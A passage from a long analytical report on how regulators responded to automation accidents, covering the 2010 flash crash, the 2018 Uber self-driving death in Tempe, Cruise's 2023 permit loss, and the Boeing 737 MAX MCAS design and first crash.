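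It is unclear how much Sarao contributed to the crash. US authorities alleged that he used an automated program to keep large, deceptive sell orders in the market until about 2:40 p.m. that day. Those orders could have helped scare off buyers, but the steepest fall began a minute after his program stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed". He had faced 22 counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. The judge gave him one year of home detention because he had spent four months in a London jail and then helped the government catch others. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, prosecutors later charged more than a dozen people with spoofing.

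By the official account, the crash fits the definition of an automation accident because nobody was directing the individual orders. Sarao's conviction complicates this only slightly, since he intended to deceive other traders but there is no sign that he intended a market collapse. His case could not have shaped most of the new rules, because regulators had adopted nearly all of them before he was arrested.

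### What regulators did, and what they had already planned

| Date adopted | Measure | Main requirement | Legal form | Proposed before the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2010 | Single-stock circuit breakers | Five-minute pause after a 10% move within five minutes | Exchange rules with SEC approval | No |
| 3 November 2010 | Market access rule | Brokers must run automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange | SEC rule | Yes, in January 2010 |
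| 8 November 2010 | Ban on stub quotes | Market makers must quote within a set distance of the best available price | Exchange rules with SEC approval | No |
| 31 May 2012 | Limit up-limit down | No trades outside a moving price band | Industry plan with SEC approval | No |
| 11 July 2012 | Consolidated audit trail | One database of all orders for US shares and options | SEC rule | No, but proposed 20 days after it |
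| May 2013 | German High-Frequency Trading Act | Licences for high-frequency traders and labels on orders from algorithms | National statute | No |
| May 2014 | MiFID II | Controls, testing and official notification for algorithmic trading across the EU | EU directive | No, though a review of the older law was due |
| 19 November 2014 | Regulation SCI | Exchanges and other central systems must test their technology, keep backups and report failures | SEC rule | No |

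The circuit breakers came quickly. On 20 May, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro told senators that the exchanges and FINRA had filed proposals for them that week. The Senate Banking Committee (2010) had called the hearing to examine the causes of the plunge and identify "what policy changes may be necessary". The SEC approved the breakers for shares in the S&P 500 within 35 days of the crash, and in September extended them to about 1,000 companies and some funds. It also approved clearer standards for cancelling trades, because firms had told investigators that uncertainty about cancellations made them reluctant to trade.

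The idea's familiarity helped. A pause had just worked in the futures market, and the New York Stock Exchange already slowed trading in volatile shares listed there, so the exchanges only needed to agree on a common trigger. Few opportunities for new rules come with a solution so nearly finished or so inexpensive for the affected companies.

The market access rule would probably have come anyway. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks, and the SEC had proposed to stop this almost four months before the crash. In January 2010 it had also asked for public comment on high-frequency trading and the structure of the stock market. The crash may have sped up the rule. Work on the audit trail also very likely began before the crash, because the SEC published a long and detailed proposal for it on 26 May 2010, only 20 days after the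 crash.

When the final report came out on 1 October, Schapiro treated it mainly as confirmation. It "reaffirms the importance of a number of the actions we have taken", she said in a statement that ThinkAdvisor (2010) published. The report also pointed towards a later improvement called limit up-limit down, which blocks bad trades rather than stopping trading after they happen, as a circuit breaker does. Exchanges calculate a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either way for large companies, and reject trades outside it. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Exchanges began replacing the 2010 breakers with this system in April 2013.

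European lawmakers went further than the Americans in one respect by writing rules specifically for algorithmic trading. Germany required a licence even for high-frequency firms that traded only their own money, and it made traders pay for sending excessive numbers of orders. MiFID II extended similar controls to the whole EU from January 2018, a year later than planned. But the law also covers investment advice, research payments and commodity trading, so the crash can explain a few of its articles at most.

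### Whether Dodd-Frank belongs on the list

President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest US financial reform since the 1930s, on 21 July 2010, 76 days after the flash crash. Anyone who counted the act as a response to the flash crash would judge this case very differently.

The Dodd-Frank Act would very likely have passed without the flash crash. The House of Representatives had passed its version in December 2009, and the Senate was already debating its own on the day of the crash, 6 May 2010. The bill mainly dealt with failing banks, mortgages and privately traded derivatives, all problems from the financial crisis of 2008.

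One provision of Dodd-Frank, an explicit ban on spoofing in futures markets, does concern the kind of trading at issue, and prosecutors used it against Sarao. But the ban took effect only in July 2011, so it could not apply to anything he did on the day of the crash, and his guilty plea is not evidence that the crash led to the ban. Dodd-Frank is best not counted as regulation triggered by the crash, although the crash may have added a little urgency.

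### Two tests of the new rules

The trading system at Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, failed on 1 August 2012. Staff had missed one of eight servers when installing new software, and new orders sent to that server activated an old, unused function. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent more than four million orders into the market in about 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, needed a rescue from outside investors within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

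The market access rule covered Knight and had been in force for about a year, but it did not prevent the accident. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on orders at the last point before they left its system. In October 2013 it fined Knight $12 million, its first penalty under the rule and far less than the trading loss. The circuit breakers also did little, because they reacted to sharp price moves rather than one firm's runaway volume and did not operate during the first 15 minutes of the trading day, when the accident began.

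The new standards for cancelling trades worked better. The exchanges cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest, so most of the loss stayed with Knight, which had caused it. The SEC also used Knight's failure to argue for Regulation SCI, which it proposed seven months later. The final version covered exchanges, clearing houses and large private trading venues but left out ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to most of Knight's business.

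The price bands had their hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when a fall in Chinese shares set off heavy selling in New York. The Dow dropped by more than 1,000 points within minutes of the opening. Limit up-limit down triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. The trades at a penny did not recur. But the pauses disrupted the pricing of funds, because arbitrageurs keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds by trading both, and they could not do so while trading in either was paused. Some funds briefly fell by more than 30%, far more than the shares they held.

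Regulators responded by adjusting existing rules, and no legislature passed a law. Over the next few years, the SEC approved better reference prices for the opening minutes of trading and a more orderly way to resume after a pause. By this time, specialists handled market failures involving computers as a routine matter, and each new incident led to a rule amendment.

### The rules that shrank or stalled

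The CFTC's Regulation AT, proposed in November 2015, was the most ambitious American attempt to regulate trading algorithms as a class. It would have required many firms that traded their own money by algorithm to register with the government, install risk controls and keep their source code available for inspection. The last requirement caused an uproar because firms regard their code as their most valuable secret, and the CFTC wanted access without a subpoena. A softer version in 2016 did not win enough support, and in June 2020 the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal. That December it adopted three short "risk principles" instead, which apply to futures exchanges and do not directly regulate trading firms. Exchanges must have rules to prevent disruptions, run checks on orders and tell the CFTC about serious failures.

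The audit trail survived, but building it was slow and expensive. It was meant to let investigators see who had traded what across every market, a task that had taken months in 2010. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 but did not approve the exchanges' detailed plan until November 2016. The exchanges missed their first reporting deadline a year later, then replaced the contractor that was building the system. Brokers began reporting data in June 2020. The law firm Katten puts the original estimate of the annual cost at $55.8 million and the later figure at more than $248 million.

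On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC's arrangement for funding the Consolidated Audit Trail was "arbitrary and capricious" and threw it out, but left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The judges objected mainly that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. In September the SEC let the operators scale back some requirements to save money, as InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reported.

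The trading firm Citadel Securities wanted the operators to stop spending money they had collected under the rejected plan. *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending* (Corso, 2026) reports that the SEC declined to act immediately. The SEC then approved a temporary arrangement on 16 March 2026 that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Citadel and the American Securities Association, a trade group, went back to the same court. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026) supports them.

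The other complaint was about privacy. A database of everyone's trades is an attractive target for hackers, and critics call it government surveillance without a warrant. In 2026 the SEC permanently stopped collecting information that identifies individual investors. As part of a review it opened that spring, it also asked whether to abolish the system. FINRA (2026), which had worked on the audit trail since the SEC first proposed it, replied that the system was essential to overseeing the market.

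On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule, take over the database and ask Congress to fund it, a plan it expects to save more than $100 million a year, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would still have to report substantially the same information. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists Citadel, Nasdaq and FINRA among those who had supported public funding for the system, and gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

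A repeal of this kind would mostly change who runs the audit trail, so it would be wrong to count the audit trail as abolished. Exchanges were required to pay for the database, but its funding would now depend on Congress, which could end it by leaving the database out of a future budget.

### How large the response was

| Measure | Result for the flash crash |
|---|---|
| Speed | 35 days to the first binding rule; about three years to the first statute, in Germany |
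| Legal force | Agency and exchange rules in the United States; statutes in Germany and the EU |
| Breadth | One sector, securities and futures trading |
| Cost to industry | Low for pauses and price bands; over $248 million a year for the audit trail at its most expensive |
| Survival | After five years, most rules in force but the audit trail unbuilt; today, price bands and broker checks in use, Regulation AT abandoned, the audit trail running with a new owner proposed |

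Measured this way, the response was quick, durable and narrow. It meets the minimum for sweeping regulation, because the German law and MiFID II cover algorithmic trading in general and the American rules apply to whole markets, but none of these rules applied to computers outside finance. The market-wide circuit breakers that the SEC tightened in 2012 were still in use in March 2020, when they halted all US share trading on four days as the pandemic spread.

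The regulatory response was arguably proportionate. Prices recovered within the hour, nobody was hurt, and a five-second pause was enough to turn the futures market around, so there seemed little reason to create a new government department. Daly was somewhat surprised that the official report made no further recommendations, but concluded that, with circuit breakers in place and an audit trail on the way, regulators could not do much more.

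The reply is mostly persuasive. A harsh law would have been hard to justify by the harm done, and the cheap measures have worked better than the expensive one. Its weakness is that its estimate of the danger depends on how one afternoon happened to end. If the fall had started at 3:50, the market would have closed before prices could recover, and investors in Asia would have started their day with the panic unresolved. Knight's collapse also came after the first round of rules, and an ordinary error, a missed server, caused it.

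The forecast said a disaster would arrive within a few years, and the flash crash is the best candidate. A forecaster could say that the flash crash was never a real disaster, so the mild response does not show what a real one would bring. That is a fair point about the politics, but it leaves the forecast with only smaller candidates, such as the South African cannon and Knight.

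## The 2018 Uber death in Tempe and the rules for self-driving cars

The next test of the forecast after the flash crash came on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Guardian's *Franken-algorithms* (2018) called it the day "tech insiders had been dreading".

### Why the car did not brake

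The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving computer, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

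The car was travelling at 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg. She was about 350 feet away, on a lit road with nothing blocking the view. Over the next few seconds, the software kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
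| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The changes in classification mattered because the software predicted an object's movement partly from its previous positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. Herzberg walked steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object. It could have predicted that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

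The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed a one-second delay, called "action suppression", for such emergencies. The delay gave the computer time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

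A rough calculation suggests that if Uber had removed both the delay and its limits on braking, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but at about 15 to 20 mph. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began, but the brakes would have needed a few tenths of a second to reach full force.

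Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking for when the computer was driving, so only the operator was left to prevent the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

Until autumn 2017, a few months before the crash, Uber put two operators in each car. It then switched to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Its self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, and the head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no safety background. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the rule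 against using phones. They dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and removed the delay. In the company's simulation of the same events, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation shows that the software could have avoided this crash, but it is weak evidence of general safety because the engineers had already studied the crash.

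### Who took the blame

The crash fits the definition of an automation accident, because a computer was driving and its errors were a main cause. But the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. It included the software's mistakes only indirectly, as a risk that Uber had failed to manage.

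A good argument for that order is that engineers expect an experimental system to fail, so safety during testing depends on the backup driver, who was not watching the road. But the NTSB also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. A company that asks one person to watch such a machine for hours should expect some lapses. Researchers have since studied how people divide blame between a human operator and a machine.

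When Arizona issued new rules for driverless cars in March 2018, state officials told Phoenix New Times that a company whose car negligently killed someone could be criminally liable "just like a person". They were discussing cars with nobody inside, whereas the Uber car in Tempe had an operator. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

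### Arizona kept its permissive rules

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, on 26 March, Governor Doug Ducey told Arizona's transportation department to suspend Uber's permission to test there. Uber's cars were already parked, so the suspension did not make the streets safer that day, but it meant Uber could no longer decide for itself when to return to Arizona.

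Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing on 20 December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. Two years later it handed the division over to Aurora, another self-driving company.

The suspension did not apply to Uber's competitors. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, began charging passengers for rides around Phoenix in December 2018.

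Ducey had issued the state's main rules, Executive Order 2018-04, only 17 days before the crash. For cars with a person inside, the order mostly required companies to obey existing laws. A company testing empty cars had to tell the state in writing that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could stop safely after a failure, and were registered and insured. The transportation department had no process for checking these statements. In November 2019, the NTSB pointed out that any other developer could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

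The order survived, and the legislature then turned much of it into law, according to Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. The official summary of the bill, Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*, still described the order as the governing rule in 2021. The bill passed the House 59 to 0 and the Senate 26 to 1, and Ducey signed it on 24 March 2021. 12News' *Self-driving car bill approved by Gov. Doug Ducey* reports that it was the first bill to impose any regulation on the industry and that it specified what a self-driving car must do after a crash. An industry group praised its "safety framework". The act would look impressive in a simple count of new laws because it is a binding statute about a whole technology, but it gave companies legal certainty for much of what they were already doing.

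There is clearer evidence from Pennsylvania that the death changed policy. In July 2018 the state published guidance for testing, and members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them. Companies testing above 25 mph had to put a second operator in the front or give a lone operator enhanced training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied. Two weeks after the crash, California loosened its rules to let companies apply to test cars with nobody inside, a change it had approved before the crash.

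### The recommendation that NHTSA refused

US states traditionally regulate drivers, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles. NHTSA had no safety standard for automated driving in 2018. It invited developers to publish reports on 12 safety topics but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen companies had submitted reports by November 2019, when California alone had given testing permits to 62 companies.

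NTSB recommended, but could not require, that NHTSA make the reports compulsory for companies testing on public roads and check whether the companies' safeguards were adequate. At the board's meeting on the crash, an NTSB investigator said some of the existing reports "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). Board member Jennifer Homendy suggested changing the subtitle of NHTSA's guidance from "A Vision for Safety" to "A Vision For Lax Safety".

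NHTSA (2020) rejected both recommendations in a letter dated 6 March. It wrote that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information, and that it considered voluntary disclosure the "best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement.

Regulation was technically difficult because nobody had an accepted test of whether a car perceives its surroundings well enough. Even without one, NHTSA could ask whether an operator has a partner and whether anybody reviews the camera footage. The lack of both was among the weaknesses behind Herzberg's death. When NHTSA asked for views on a possible safety framework, NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) attached a list of recommendations on automated vehicles that still needed action from NHTSA and others.

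### The bills that failed in Congress

In the spring of 2018, Congress was closer to loosening the rules than to tightening them. The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded vote in September 2017, and a Senate committee had approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, a month later. Both would have overridden state rules on the design and performance of self-driving cars. They would also have let NHTSA exempt many more vehicles from existing safety standards. The House bill would have raised the limit for each manufacturer in stages from 2,500 vehicles a year to 100,000.

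The AV START Act never reached a vote in the full Senate, and both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2019. The Senate bill had already stalled before Herzberg's death. Several Democratic senators had been blocking quick passage for months, and five of them set out their objections in a letter dated 14 March 2018, four days before the crash. They opposed its override of state rules and thought its safety provisions were too weak. Trial lawyers and some senators later pressed for limits on arbitration clauses, which can prevent injured passengers from suing.

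The death gave opponents a vivid example, and surveys soon showed more public fear of self-driving cars. Supporters also cited the death. Senator John Thune, the bill's sponsor, said it showed the need for laws designed for these vehicles. He tried for the rest of the year to pass the bill or attach it to other legislation.

The crash probably did not decide the fate of the 2018 bill, though it probably reduced the chances of passage somewhat. The best evidence is that the same disagreement could still hold up a bill eight years later, when the death was no longer news. Later attempts failed too, and a new SELF DRIVE Act advanced from a House subcommittee on 10 February 2026 by only 12 votes to 11. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) reports that every Democrat opposed it because it would override state authority. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored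 the bill, withdrew her support and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

Blocking a permissive law is not sweeping regulation either, because it adds no new rule. The two bills would even have added some regulation by requiring developers to submit safety reports to the government, much as the NTSB later recommended. But because the bills failed, the states remained free to act, and California used its powers against a self-driving company in 2023.

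### Cruise loses its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise had told officials about the first impact but had not pointed out the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, that a poor internet connection sometimes prevented this, and that staff did not describe what the video showed.

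Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension and recalled 950 cars in November. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. The crash had led to the loss of Cruise's permits and set it back by more than a year, but it was only one cause of the withdrawal, since GM cited the time and money needed to compete.

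Cruise's 2023 crash in San Francisco killed nobody, but it did more damage to Cruise than Herzberg's death did to Uber. California could act at once through its existing permit system, its officials felt misled, and there was no human operator in the car to blame. Relations between Cruise and the state were already poor because in August the state had told the company to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

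The response remained narrow. Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand in the same city. California did pass a law in September 2024 that allows police, starting in July 2026, to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The law also addressed other complaints, such as blocked emergency vehicles, so Cruise was only part of the reason for it.

### Federal rules from 2021 to 2026

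NHTSA issued its first binding order on automated driving in June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death and under a new president. The order required over 100 companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems or driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, with the most serious reported within a day. NHTSA used its existing power to demand information and set no standard for how a car should drive. By then it was also investigating a series of Autopilot crashes, so the Tempe crash was at most one of several causes of the order.

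In April 2025 the Department of Transportation announced a new framework for automated vehicles, with the stated aims of safety, innovation and commercial deployment. It expanded an exemption programme to include vehicles built in the United States and kept the reporting order in a weaker form. Companies now had five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash if the only listed consequence was a towed vehicle, and a $1,000 threshold excluded many minor collisions. According to NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the crash reports, at least for driver assistance, are also less useful than they could be because NHTSA never set requirements for what the cars must record.

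In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will drive. It also plans to define the driving skills an automated vehicle must have and design tests for them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Officials hope to finish before President Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. If they succeed, the result could be much closer to sweeping regulation than anything that followed the Tempe crash.

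The reasons given for the new standards have little to do with Herzberg's death. Claims Journal cites Waymo cars that drove through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses, and self-driving cars that got in the way of emergency crews. An objective standard would also benefit manufacturers, who would know for certain whether a vehicle complies.

Existing standards apply in the meantime. *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reported that in September NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla had put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without the exemption it needed. Amazon-owned Zoox had received an exemption that summer.

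Congress has made more progress on lorries than on cars. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal law dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would set safety standards, override state laws and permit cars without steering wheels. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already did and allowed commercial use without even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

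A House committee approved rules for self-driving lorries by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, as part of a $580 billion transport bill. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) describe the terms in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, but despite the title, the full House had not yet voted when they wrote in June. The Department of Transportation would have two years to create a national standard. Manufacturers would then have to show with documented evidence that a vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The bill would also make crash reporting a statutory duty and require a person on board when a lorry carries hazardous materials or a bus carries mainly children.

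States have kept writing their own rules. Texas, which had long left the industry largely alone, passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially. The law took effect in 2026. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) mentions a Waymo car that tried to drive the wrong way along a Houston motorway lane in March 2026 and another that entered floodwater in April. Both incidents happened after the law was passed, so neither could have prompted it. In San Francisco, traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut have brought new scrutiny of Waymo, and the city has taken its complaints to Washington, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth,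 2026) reports public wariness and lawsuits over driverless lorries.

### How large the response was

| Measure | Tempe, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8 days to Uber's suspension; about three years to a statute, in Arizona | 22 days to the permit suspension; almost a year to a statute, in California |
| Legal force | Suspension of one firm, then a largely permissive state statute and a federal reporting order | Suspension of one firm, then a state statute on traffic violations |
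| Breadth | Uber at first; later the whole industry, but only for crash reports at federal level | Cruise at first; later all driverless cars in California |
| Cost to industry | High for Uber, low for its competitors | Very high for Cruise, low for its competitors |
| Survival | After five years, reporting order in force; in mid-2026, still in force but weaker | Too early for the five-year test; state law in effect since July 2026 |

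The 2021 reporting order is the strongest candidate for sweeping regulation after the Tempe crash because it applies to a whole class of technology. Even if the crash had been its only cause, the order would barely count as sweeping. It requires companies to report crashes after they happen, but it does not require them to put a second person in a test car or leave the emergency brakes switched on.

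Financial regulators had an easy, familiar remedy available after the flash crash, but road regulators had no accepted safety test for self-driving cars after the Tempe crash, and NHTSA gave that as a reason for not acting. The simpler precautions that Uber adopted, such as a second operator and a camera that detects inattention, were ready to use within nine months of the crash, but neither Arizona nor NHTSA required them.

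## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the reform of aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers in the United States, whereas road regulators had no accepted safety test for self-driving cars. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The crashes led Congress to pass a law on aircraft certification, but neither the flash crash nor the Tempe death had led to a similar law on trading or self-driving cars.

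The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and harshly criticized both Boeing and the FAA, but much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test documents.

### How MCAS pushed the nose down

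Boeing updated the 737, a 1960s design, as the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit higher and further forward. When the nose was already high, the engines tended to lift it further, and the pilot's controls felt lighter than certification rules allowed. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

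MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had a sensor for it on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. It worked as follows:

1. While a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, the sensor reported a steep angle.
2. MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This lasted up to about nine seconds.
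3. If the pilot pressed the trim switch on the control column, MCAS stopped and the pilot could bring the nose back up.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again if the sensor still reported a steep angle.

The cycle ended when the nose came down if the sensor was working, but a sensor stuck on a false high reading could keep it going until the pilots cut power to the stabiliser or the aircraft hit the ground.

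The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that allowed 2.5 degrees at low speed, so two uninterrupted activations could take the stabiliser close to its limit. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a part failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House committee that when he approved the change he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

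Other Boeing employees had spotted both weaknesses. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague thought it was not, but added that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could end up with the stabiliser far out of position, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

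### What Boeing did not tell pilots

Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Within hours of the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to play MCAS down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. According to the notes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's staff decided to describe it as an addition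 to an existing system. The FAA eventually approved computer-based training that it thought pilots could finish in about two hours.

Boeing also knew that pilots might react too slowly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or their pilots.

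An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed also did not work on most of the fleet, because a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 but decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. It kept delivering the aircraft, and by the time of the first crash it had delivered about 200 without a working alert.

### The first crash and the 132 days after it

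The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognised the problem with the stabiliser and told the crew to turn off its power using two switches. The aircraft landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several cockpit warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

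The next crew took off in the same aircraft without this information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it amid confusing alarms. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A diver later died while searching for bodies.

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order about an unsafe aircraft. In it, the agency described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, including the two switches. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference before issuing the directive. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

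In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software.

The estimate implied much less danger in the short run. If the fleet flew for 30 years, fifteen crashes would mean one every two years on average, or about a one-in-six chance of a crash in any 132-day period. The estimate also allowed for thousands of future aircraft, while airlines had only 387 when the grounding began, based on figures in Fortune (2020). If the eventual fleet were ten times as large, the chance of a crash in those 132 days would fall to under 2%. An agency that expected a repair within months might well have considered that risk tolerable.

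But the crash in Indonesia was a reason to doubt the estimate. On the same assumptions, the chance of even one crash in the MAX's first 17 months of service would have been at most about 7%, so either Lion Air had been very unlucky or the aircraft was more dangerous than the FAA had estimated.

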